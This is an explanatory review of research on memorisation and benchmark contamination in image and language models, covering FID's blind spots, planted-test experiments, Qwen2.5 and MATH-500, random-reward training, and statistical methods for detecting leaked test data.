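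Comparing generated images with held-out images instead of training images does not make FID detect copying. Training and held-out images come from the same source, so in large sets the averages and covariances that FID compares are almost the same, and copies of the training images match both. In Marion and Wu's experiments, FID was nearly identical against training and held-out images, even as the model went from producing new images to producing copies. Bonnaire and colleagues found that FID stayed flat while the share of copies rose.

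*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) found that FID did not detect memorisation in an older type of generator. FID is still used, but some researchers now treat it with caution. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses it only as a secondary measure, because a model can improve its score by reproducing the reference images.

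*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a public competition on the platform Kaggle that offered a prize for a good score. The 924 teams built generators from 20,579 photographs of dogs. Some participants deliberately built models that stored the photographs, and these models achieved some of the best FIDs. One was outwardly designed like an ordinary generator but was trained to return a particular photograph for each input code. The organisers banned this approach after a long debate.

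Among 500 entries that followed the rules, FID and closeness to the training images correlated above 0.95. Some correlation is expected, since a better picture of a dog is closer to real photographs of dogs. But the correlation was also high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary generators also memorise unintentionally. Their evidence is suggestive, but they did not check whether the better entries were equally close to photographs outside the training set, which would indicate quality rather than memorisation.

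Fréchet Audio Distance applies the same formula to sound. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that it depends heavily on which network and reference recordings researchers choose, and correlates only weakly with people's musical preferences.

Copying does not always improve the distance, however. In Messina and colleagues' experiment, steering the model away from the training data improved the distance from 0.17 to 0.15 with CLAP and from 4.27 to 2.57 with MERT. They call this counterintuitive and suggest that the unsteered model produced repetitive clips that lacked the variety of the reference recordings. A model scores well if its copies cover the whole range of the reference set but can score badly if it copies only a few items, so the score does not show how much a model copies.

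### Measures that detect copying

Bai and colleagues added a penalty for copying to FID. They measured the distance between each generated image and its nearest training image as one minus the cosine similarity of their feature vectors, then averaged these distances. If the average, s, fell below a threshold, they multiplied FID by about 1/s, so an average of 0.1 would make the score about ten times worse. The penalty detected most of the cheating, but some participants escaped it by altering the copies slightly, so the organisers also had to read the code of the leading entries.

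Bonnaire and colleagues applied a one-third rule to each generated image separately. An image counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. If those distances are 2 and 10, for example, the ratio is 0.2 and the image counts as a copy. The rule fails when the training set contains duplicates. If the two nearest training images are identical photographs at a distance of 2, the ratio is 1, and the rule classifies the generated image as new even if it is a copy. Models are especially likely to copy duplicated images, so researchers need to remove duplicates before applying the rule.

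Shifting or cropping a copied image can also make it look distant from the original when distance is measured in pixels. Marion and Wu instead used a network designed to recognise copied images and counted a similarity above 0.6 as memorisation. The choice of network affects other comparisons too. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that FID does not reflect how realistic people find images from diffusion models, and they recommend replacing Inception with a newer network, DINOv2. They also found memorisation on CIFAR-10, but not necessarily on larger, more varied collections such as ImageNet.

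None of these thresholds shows how many matches would occur without memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi address this by comparing the generated images with real images held out of training. They count the generated images that nearly coincide with a training image and subtract the number that nearly coincide with a held-out one. Without memorisation, generated images should be no more likely to match training images than held-out images drawn in the same way. They then pool the real images and, 199 times, relabel them at random as "training" or "held-out" and recalculate the difference. If the true labels give a larger difference than every random relabelling, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1 in 200.

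They tried the new test on 4 generators that copied and 24 that copied essentially nothing. It detected all 4 and wrongly flagged none of the others. It also detected 10 copies planted among 500 otherwise new images. An older test, which checks whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out images do, flagged 10 of the 24. It can flag a generator that hasn't memorised anything, because a generator that produces only very typical images will be close to most real images, whether or not it has seen them.

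The test is exact only if the held-out images are a random sample from the same collection as the training images. No such sample exists for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Majhi and Bagchi therefore took 61 images that a public benchmark lists as memorised by the model and tested each one separately. They generated pictures from prompts known to trigger these images, and did the same for control images that the model had not memorised. With an expected false-discovery rate of at most 5%, the test confirmed 36 of the 61. For the other 25, the generated pictures were not consistently closer to the supposed original than expected from the controls. A variant designed to detect occasional copies among the generated pictures confirmed 46.

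## A mathematics test planted in the training data of language models

A mathematics solution copied from training data is harder to spot than a copied photograph, because a problem usually has one correct answer and most tests check only that answer. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying can add to a score on such a test. They planted known numbers of copies of the test in the training data of small language models.

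### From one copy to 3,162

The test was MATH, a public set of competition problems with worked solutions. Its test portion has 5,000 problems, or about 1.4 million tokens. The researchers trained models of five sizes, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text. Each model got 20 tokens per parameter. This "Chinchilla" ratio, named after an earlier language model, makes roughly the best use of a given amount of computation. They shuffled between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test portion into the web text, removing an equal amount of web text to keep the total constant.

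They used two measures, accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of problems for which the model's solution ends in an answer equivalent to the correct one. Loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of the reference solution. It is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of about 2.

The accuracy measure was faulty. When the researchers ran a widely used scoring program on the benchmark's own reference solutions, it marked only about 70% of them correct, because it removed notation that a later step needed to find the final answer. The developers have since fixed the error, but MATH scores calculated with versions from before August 2025 may be too low.

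Accuracy hardly changed with ten copies or fewer. It rose sharply at around 100 copies and was nearly perfect at 316. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The number of copies of the test is a misleading measure of the dose, because the larger models had more training text and each copy made up a smaller share of it. The shares below follow from the size of the test and the 20-to-1 ratio.

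| Model | Training tokens | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 316 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 million parameters | 0.68 billion | 0.2% | 2% | 21% | 65% |
| 344 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |

Only the largest model's training data was big enough to hold 3,162 copies of the test, which would make up 64% of the total. Meta's Llama 3 was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, and it would take more than 200,000 copies to make up 2% of a corpus that size. The jump near 100 copies therefore does not show how many copies would affect a commercial model. Commercial models are also far larger, and larger models memorise from fewer copies.

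### What a single copy is worth

For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the different model sizes:

> loss = E + K ÷ C^α

C is the amount of computation used in training, and E, K and α are constants that make the curve fit. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, which is therefore called the irreducible error. For example, if E is 2, α is 0.5 and the second term starts at 1, then 100 times as much computation lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.1, but no amount can lower it below 2.

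Without contamination, E was 3.594, and with 316 copies it was 0.0347. (The paper also gives the first figure as 0.359, probably by mistake, since that would mean a perplexity of 1.4 for models that solved almost none of the problems.) Almost all the models trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that one copy can lower the loss more than unlimited computation on clean web text can.

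This is a claim about loss. One copy made the reference solutions more probable but hardly helped the models solve any problems.

The claim also depends on a long extrapolation. Each curve fits three constants to at most five model sizes, and the largest model used only about 100 times as much computation as the smallest. A curve can fit such data well and still be wrong about unlimited computation. A loss of 3.594 is a perplexity of 36, which seems very high for the best a model could do with unlimited computation, so the five small models probably reveal little about that limit.

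The experiment also has no control for subject matter, unlike the recogniser experiment with planted books. Competition mathematics is rare in ordinary web text, so a single copy of the test exposes a model to the notation, the solution layout and the usual methods. Training on other competition problems might have lowered the loss almost as much.

Several results suggest the missing control matters. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave their uncontaminated models extra training on MATH's official training problems, the loss on the test problems fell considerably. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replaced 0.09% of a model's training data with synthetic school-level reasoning problems. The model became much better at new problems of this kind, and slightly better at ones that needed more steps than any it had trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on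 reworded items from the programming test MBPP also raised scores on another programming test, HumanEval.

The obvious control would be to plant the MATH training problems in one model's training data and an equal amount of the test in another's, so that any difference in test loss would come from the particular problems. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their result seems to conflict with earlier work in which models could not memorise a text word for word from a single exposure. They suggest that the reason may be that MATH is very unlike the rest of the training data.

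### Why long solutions are hard to recite

Reciting a solution is harder than picking a memorised option in a multiple-choice test, because the model has to produce dozens or hundreds of tokens without a mistake. The error rate depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token.

At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. At a higher temperature T, it raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token at random according to these new probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 99% to the right token and 1% to a single wrong token at every step of a memorised solution. The chance of reciting the whole solution is the chance of drawing the right token at one step, raised to the power of the number of tokens.

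| Temperature | Right token at one step | Whole 60-token solution | Whole 400-token solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 99% | 96% |
| 1 | 99% | 55% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 95.5% | 6% | 0% |

The example is stricter than a real test, where a solution that says "so" instead of "thus" can still be correct, but the measured results were similar. Accuracy was stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

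The same change cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in models trained on 1,000 copies of the test, but only by a factor of about 2 in models trained on fewer than ten. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using the size of this drop to test for contamination, arguing that real reasoning still works under random sampling. However, none of their models could reason well about these problems, so the experiment does not show how a capable model's accuracy would change. Such a model can also make a wrong choice in a long solution, although it may be able to notice the mistake or reach the answer another way.

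Accuracy also fell as solutions got longer. At the highest contamination levels the decline was roughly exponential, as the calculation above predicts for a constant chance of error. At lower levels it was closer to a power law, which falls more slowly for long solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues call the power law consistent with robust reasoning, but uneven memorisation could produce a similar curve. If the chance of error per token is 0.1% for half the solutions and 5% for the other half, average accuracy is 49% at 60 tokens and still 34% at 400, with nearly all the correct solutions coming from the well-memorised half. If all solutions had the same error rate, accuracy would fall from 49% to below 1% over the same range.

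Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach 800 tokens, and even the most contaminated models predicted the late tokens of these solutions less well. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the kind of problem that needs a long solution, so length may not be the only reason that longer solutions are harder to memorise.

### Later fine-tuning and altered problems

Developers usually follow the main training with fine-tuning, a shorter round on chosen examples. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, test loss fell in models whose earlier training data contained fewer than ten copies of the test, stayed the same at ten and rose above that. Their explanation is that fine-tuning taught every model some mathematics but also overwrote memorised solutions, and that the heavily contaminated models had more of these to lose. If a benchmark score drops after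 sensible fine-tuning, the earlier score may therefore have depended on memory.

Changing the numbers in the test problems would be a more direct check, because a model that has memorised a solution will tend to give the old answer, while one that has learned the method will give the new one. But the check is not very informative for models this small. They score close to zero without contamination, so they would be expected to fail the altered problems whether or not the planted copies had taught them anything general.

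The Hubble models, which have up to 8 billion parameters, are more informative. Wei and colleagues planted WinoGrande, among other tests, in their training data. In WinoGrande, the task is to work out which of two things a word refers to. Many items come in pairs where a small change reverses the answer, as in "The lamp did not fit in the box because it was too big" and "too small". The contaminated models did worse on the partners of planted items than on items unrelated to anything planted, presumably because they repeated the memorised answer. They also failed to transfer what they had memorised to another format. When an item appeared in training as a completed sentence and in the test as a multiple-choice question, planting more copies of it sometimes lowered accuracy.

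Memorisation and learning can also happen together. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned on logic puzzles memorised them perfectly and failed on slight variations, yet also became better at reasoning. Failure on an altered item is good evidence that the model memorised the original, but it does not prove that the model learned nothing else.

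### Whether more training text dilutes the effect

Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra text makes contamination harmless. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and divided the questions at random into groups. They planted each group in the training data 4, 12, 32 or 144 times, or left it out. The groups were therefore equally hard, so the difference in accuracy between planted and unplanted questions directly measures how much contamination inflates scores.

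The table gives accuracy at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Not planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

The 350-million-parameter model is almost the same size as Schaeffer and colleagues' largest, and both had the same ratio of text to parameters. Four copies raised its accuracy by 11 points, while ten copies of MATH barely affected the models that had to write out solutions. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this result given the difference between choosing an answer and reciting a solution.

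More training text reduced the inflation. In the smallest model, 12 copies of a question added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text but gave no measurable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, Bordt and colleagues planted questions only between the first and second Chinchilla amounts, then continued training on clean text. After five more Chinchilla amounts, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage left.

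Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, is part of the explanation. If the fraction is 0.00001, only about 37% of an early update remains after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was even faster than this, so new text must also overwrite old material. Schaeffer and colleagues trained without weight decay and still saw dilution. Training on up to 16 times as much fresh text raised the loss on MATH in their heavily contaminated models but lowered it in lightly contaminated ones.

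Complete forgetting depends on favourable conditions, however. When Bordt and colleagues followed the contamination with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens instead of fresh text, some of the advantage remained, which matters because developers often reuse good training text. The timing of the copies matters too. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on seven times the Chinchilla amount, with the copies spread over the whole run. Four copies added only about 1 point, but 144 copies added 19. The fully forgotten questions had made up about twelve times as large a share of the training text, but they appeared early and in the training of a smaller model.

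Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly in Hubble models with 1 billion parameters. Planted texts had no measurable effect on the final model if they appeared only in the first quarter of training. They had a stronger effect when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues had found the strongest effect for evenly spaced copies, but the positions in their comparison differed only by chance, so the copies were much less concentrated.

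An earlier version of Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, *The Contamination Paradox*, proposes that how much a model memorises a test depends on the model's capacity (its number of parameters) and its incentive (how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss). The incentive depends on the test's share of the training text. The proposal explains most of the results, including the weaker effects in the Hubble models trained on more text. It does not explain timing or the recogniser experiment, in which the planted books had about the same effect with four times as much text.

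The most realistic evidence comes from OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained version, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. A few early copies therefore probably add little to a large model's score. Many copies, or copies in the carefully selected text that developers often save for the end of training, could add much more.

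### Qwen2.5 and the missing halves of problems

MATH has also leaked into training data without any experimenter planting it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a family of open models with unusually good mathematics scores. They gave the models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, and let them continue. They compared the results with those of Meta's Llama, and with results on LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

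| Given the first 60% of each problem | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition and none from 2025. Mathematical skill cannot explain this, because the missing part of a problem usually contains numbers and conditions that nobody could work out from the rest. The problems, and probably many solutions, must have been in the training data. These figures don't show how much this inflated Qwen's MATH-500 score, because the model might have solved many of the same problems without having seen them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues themselves describe its performance on the newer tests as superior.

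The finding cast doubt on a series of results in reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts many problems, a program gives each attempt a reward, and the model's weights change to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that even random rewards improved Qwen2.5's performance on MATH-500, but not Llama's.

Part of the apparent gain came from a low starting point. The Qwen2.5 base models score much worse when their input is formatted as a chat, which they had not been trained on. Without that format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was about as accurate before reinforcement learning as after it.

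Wu, Zhang and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards mainly to memorisation. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions at random, which could not have been in Qwen's training data. On problems with five or ten steps, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

They also proposed a mechanism by which random rewards could reinforce a memorised answer. Random rewards should push a token's probability up as often as down, but the training method also corrects changes of more than 20% of the starting value. If a token starts at 50%, the method pushes it back down when it rises above 60% and back up when it falls below 40%, so the corrections balance. If a token starts at 85%, the method pushes it back up when it falls below 68%, but never pushes it down, because its probability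 would have to exceed 102%. On balance, this makes likely tokens likelier, including those of a memorised answer.

The mechanism would work just as well for a token that is likely because the model is good at mathematics. The arithmetic test does not fully separate the two explanations either, because long calculations with decimals differ from MATH-500 problems in difficulty and type as well as in novelty. Wu, Zhang and colleagues say that their results rule out mathematical ability as the cause, but this comparison does not support so strong a claim.

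### Random rewards on unseen problems

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, disputed the explanation. They looked for tasks that a model was already fairly good at but could not complete from a partial prompt. Two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test meant to depend little on prior knowledge, met both conditions. The table includes one of them, Operation.

| Test and model | Exact completions from 60% of the problem | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
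| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Operation, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Operation, Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so the effect does not require leaked test items. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that the effect depends on whether the model can already solve a task within several attempts, and that training then makes the model's success more consistent. A model that fails to complete a test item may still have trained on reworded copies or similar exercises, but that would be a different explanation from recall of the test itself.

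Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on synthetic arithmetic problems. They compared two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from soon after developers switched to a selected mixture with more task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same written attempts with the same random rewards, so the difference between their gains must come from what each had already learned. When the earlier version had written the attempts, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on average and the later version's by 4.5. When the later version had written them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

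In a further experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The training apparently made the model better at using skills it already had, since there were no problems to learn from.

The average effect is much smaller than the effect in the best runs. One run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group of 16 runs was only 4.5 points. To pick out the successful run, someone has to score all of them on problems with known answers, which supplies the information about correctness that the random rewards lacked.

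The dispute continues, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) again attributes such gains to memorisation shortcuts. There is strong evidence both that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500 and that random rewards can work without leaked test items, but how much each contributed to the gains on MATH-500 remains unknown. A new training method that improves Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 therefore needs testing on unseen problems and on other models before anyone can credit it with improving reasoning.

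### Problems that nobody had solved

New problems can still closely resemble old ones. A stricter test uses problems that were unsolved when developers collected the training data, so the data could not contain a correct solution. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a benchmark of unsolved questions that Nie and colleagues released in 2025 for this reason.

If a model then proves an open conjecture, it cannot have recited the proof. It may have combined known theorems and techniques from its training data, but applying them to an unsolved problem is generalisation. Researchers still have to check the literature, because problems listed as open sometimes have a forgotten solution in an old paper or follow easily from a result in another field. If the model can search the web, they also have to make sure that nobody published a solution in the meantime. Because there is no answer key, experts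 or a proof-checking program must verify the argument.

Such a proof is evidence about one problem. It does not give a success rate unless the developers also report which problems the model failed and how many attempts they allowed. It also does not show how much memorisation has inflated the model's score on any benchmark. A model that has memorised some problems can still be able to solve others, so it could prove a new theorem even if leaked solutions had added 12 points to its MATH score.

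## Detecting overlap when the training data are closed

Researchers could search the Pile for audiobook texts because its developers had published it. The companies behind the leading language models mostly keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for traces of a test in the model. One trace was Qwen2.5's ability to fill in the missing halves of mathematics problems. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) examined how much such a result proves.

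### Deleting the texts that a model can complete

In a completion test, the tester gives a model the opening of a text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then ran this test on the first 50 tokens of every training document. Given the first 25 tokens, the model reproduced the next 25 exactly for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest.

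The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences. The share was similar for models of other sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

This may not show that completion tests are unreliable, because the researchers had deleted only exact copies. They searched the original training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen surviving sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. One surviving sequence was the opening of the US Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Deleting that version leaves the usual wording in other documents. Other surviving sequences followed a simple pattern, such as a list of consecutive months or a table of bulk discounts.

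The researchers then repeated the experiment with stricter deletions, removing every passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. At five tokens, the new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had produced distinctive text independently.

Nearly all the distinctive completions depended on the training data containing the same text or a near-duplicate. That is fairly reassuring for someone checking whether a benchmark has leaked, since a near-duplicate of a test item can help a model almost as much as the item itself. But the largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, and a much larger one might reconstruct more text from fragments that match it less closely.

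### Why no run length defines a copy

The experiment is stronger evidence against a common definition, under which a text is in the training data if it shares at least one run of n words or tokens (an n-gram) with the data. Developers use similar rules to report contamination. Liu and colleagues cite a run of 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3.

Suppose a test contains the sentence "the committee will meet again on Tuesday to vote on a new bridge", and the training data contain "the committee will gather again on Tuesday and vote on a second bridge". The longest run of words they share is three words long. If a match requires four consecutive words (n = 4), the test sentence counts as absent from the training data, although the model has seen almost all of it. If a match requires three (n = 3), the sentence counts as present, but it would also count as present if the only match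 were "the committee will" in an unrelated news report.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the definition. They chose texts too recent to be in the models' training data, including part of a news article and a company's blog post. They produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each text, for example by replacing tokens with random ones, so that no version shared a run of n tokens with the original. After brief extra training on the garbled versions, many of the models could complete the original. With about half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters recited one of the texts word for word. The method works because each version is garbled in different places, so the model can piece the text together from all of them.

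A dishonest developer could train on a benchmark in this way and truthfully report that no n-gram from it was in the training data. The experiment doesn't show that anyone has done so.

### Comparing completions with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues agree that a completion proves little by itself, but they think Liu and colleagues' conclusion is too strong, partly because near-duplicates of the "deleted" sequences were still in the training data. They recommend running the same test on matched text, which comes from the same kind of source but cannot have been in the training data. The success rate on matched text shows how often the model completes a passage just because it is predictable.

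The Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 tested continuations of 10 and 50 tokens. The matched passages came from entries dated 2024, after the model's training data ended. Predictability accounted for about a quarter of the 10-token completions. The table gives the percentages as numbers of passages.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages completed | Expected from predictability | Difference |
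| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 tokens | 377 of 5,000 | 92 | 285 |
| 50 tokens | 37 of 5,000 | 2 | 35 |

The longer test finds far fewer passages, but predictability accounts for only about 5% of its completions. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the model completed only one of the later passages, and that one turned out to overlap with the training data.

These rates do not show which of the 377 passages the model memorised. To judge a single passage, Cooper and colleagues use the probability that the model gives to the correct continuation and rank it among the probabilities for matched unseen passages:

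> p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (number of unseen passages + 1)

If a passage scores higher than all of 99 unseen passages, its p-value is 1/100, meaning that an unseen passage would score this high only 1% of the time. With a cut-off of 1%, a tester who checks 1,000 unseen passages should expect about 10 false alarms.

A failed completion test does not show that a text was absent from the training data. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1's training data, with a later book by the same author, after removing older quotations from the later book. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages that were more probable than anything left in the later book, but only 12.3% lay in passages probable enough for the model to produce within 100,000 attempts.

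Good matched text is not always available. For example, there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers would have to use other detective fiction, which is a looser match. For a benchmark, the closest match is usually a set of newer problems from the same source. The comparison of MATH-500 with LiveMathBench came close to this, although the two tests may differ in more than their dates.

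### Ordinary chatbot answers and human writing

Matched comparisons also help when models reproduce training text that nobody was trying to extract. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots ordinary writing tasks, such as a tutorial on changing a tyre. They searched 10 terabytes of web text for every string of at least 50 characters in the answers. Depending on the model, 7–15% of the output consisted of strings found in that text. The share was highest for encyclopaedia entries, at over 27%.

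Some of the matching text is common phrasing. One model wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which many people have written independently. The researchers therefore ran the same search on stories, explanations and film reviews people posted online after the models' training data ended. In all three groups, the median share of matching text was zero.

For film reviews, however, the human average was over 7%, because a few people had copied whole reviews. Of 135 human reviews that matched older web text almost entirely, 101 were copies of earlier reviews on the same site and 21 came from other sites. A comparison group can have its own overlap with the web, and here that made the chatbots look better than they should.

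The comparison shows that chatbots repeat existing text more than people do, but it does not show that 7–15% of their output is memorised in the counterfactual sense. When the chatbots wrote news articles about real events, the share of matching text was almost twice as high for events before their training cutoff as for later ones, which suggests that memorisation causes a good part of the overlap.

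### Membership inference

A model may have trained on an item without being able to reproduce it. Membership inference tests whether the model assigns the item an unusually high probability, which is a weaker sign of training. The tester obtains the model's probability for each token, combines them into a score and flags the item if the score exceeds a threshold.

The simplest score is the average log-probability of all tokens. Another averages only the least probable ones, on the theory that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability. Suppose the two least probable tokens in a ten-token sentence have probabilities of 0.1% and 1%. Their natural logarithms average −5.8. If training on the sentence raises the probabilities to 5% and 10%, the average becomes −2.6.

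A sentence full of common phrases would also score well, even if it was not in the training data. Some methods try to correct for this by comparing the score with another model's score for the same sentence, or with scores for slightly altered versions of it.

Even so, the results are poor. *Excess Separability* reviews a 2024 evaluation in which Duan and others tested such methods on Pythia models, using the training and held-out parts of the Pile. Accuracy was barely above chance. Pythia had seen most of this very large corpus only about once, and near-duplicates made the two parts harder to tell apart.

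Some earlier tests had given much better results, but their unseen texts were newer than their training texts. Das and colleagues showed that, on several of these tests, a classifier could separate the two groups without using the language model, because the groups differed in topic and style. Comparing a benchmark from 2021 with questions written in 2026 creates the same problem.

Membership inference is more useful for a whole test set than for single items. Suppose a seen item scores higher than a comparable unseen one 51% of the time. That is too small an edge to judge a single item by. But over 10,000 independent pairs, the seen item should score higher about 5,100 times, whereas chance would give 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. A difference of two standard deviations is fairly good evidence of overlap, provided the pairs are comparable.

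### The order of the test items

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination without needing comparable unseen items. They compare the probability a model assigns to a benchmark's items in their original order with the probability it assigns to the same items in other orders. The original order is often arbitrary, so it should be more probable than the others only if the model was trained on the benchmark's file and may have learned which item follows which.

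The simplest version of the test has three steps:

1. Join the items in their published order and obtain the model's probability for the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items many times and obtain the probability for each shuffled text.
3. Count how many shuffled texts are more probable than the published one.

The p-value comes from the same formula as before, with shuffled orders in place of unseen passages. If 2 of 99 shuffled orders are more probable than the published order, p = (1 + 2) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03. An arbitrary order would rank that high 3% of the time.

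With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, and stronger evidence would require an impractical number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into consecutive blocks and shuffle the items within each. For every block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. If the model has not seen the file, these differences should average about zero.

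Suppose five blocks give differences of 3, 1, 4, −1 and 3. Their mean and standard deviation are both 2, so the standard error of the mean is 2 ÷ √5 = 0.89. Dividing the mean by this gives t = 2.24, and a one-sided t-test then gives a p-value of about 0.045. With the same mean and standard deviation over 50 blocks, t would be 7.1 and p would be below one in a hundred million.

To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. The method missed all three sets planted once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. For every set planted 10 times or more, p was below one in a billion. Further experiments suggested that detection becomes reliable at around four copies.

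They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, on up to eight benchmarks each, with a model trained only on biomedical papers as a control. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Across the four models' 31 results, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 3% even if nothing had leaked, so Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline.

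The method is valid only if the published order is arbitrary. Numbered questions, or similar questions placed next to each other, could make the original order more probable under any model. The researchers excluded 14 of the files in the exam benchmark MMLU partly for this reason. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle the items before publishing them.

The test also detects a leak only if the model was trained on the file in its published order. It would miss reworded questions, questions scattered across different web pages and a file that the developer shuffled before training. It needs the model's probabilities, which online services do not always provide. A low p-value is strong evidence that the file leaked, but it does not measure how much the leak raised the score.

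### Probing a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents a text as lists of numbers. If these numbers differ between training texts and new texts, a simple classifier called a probe might be able to use them to distinguish the two, even when the model's output shows no difference. An earlier probe appeared to work, but the training texts and new texts it was tested on came from different periods. When both came from the same benchmarks, its success rate was 52–54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

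*Excess Separability*, published in August 2026, tries to remove the influence of date and style as follows:

1. Collect the suspected items and twice as many reference items that should be absent from the training data but otherwise similar.
2. Give the model each question without its answer and record the numbers at every layer. Including the answer could let the probe detect whether the model can solve the question.
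3. At each layer, train a probe to separate suspected items from half of the reference items, and measure its accuracy on items left out of its training.
4. Split the other reference items into two groups with different surface features, such as length, and train probes to separate those. Neither group was in the training data, so this accuracy estimates the effect of style.
5. Subtract the second set of accuracies from the first and examine how the remainder changes from layer to layer.
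6. Repeat the analysis with randomly reassigned labels to find out how often chance gives a result as large.

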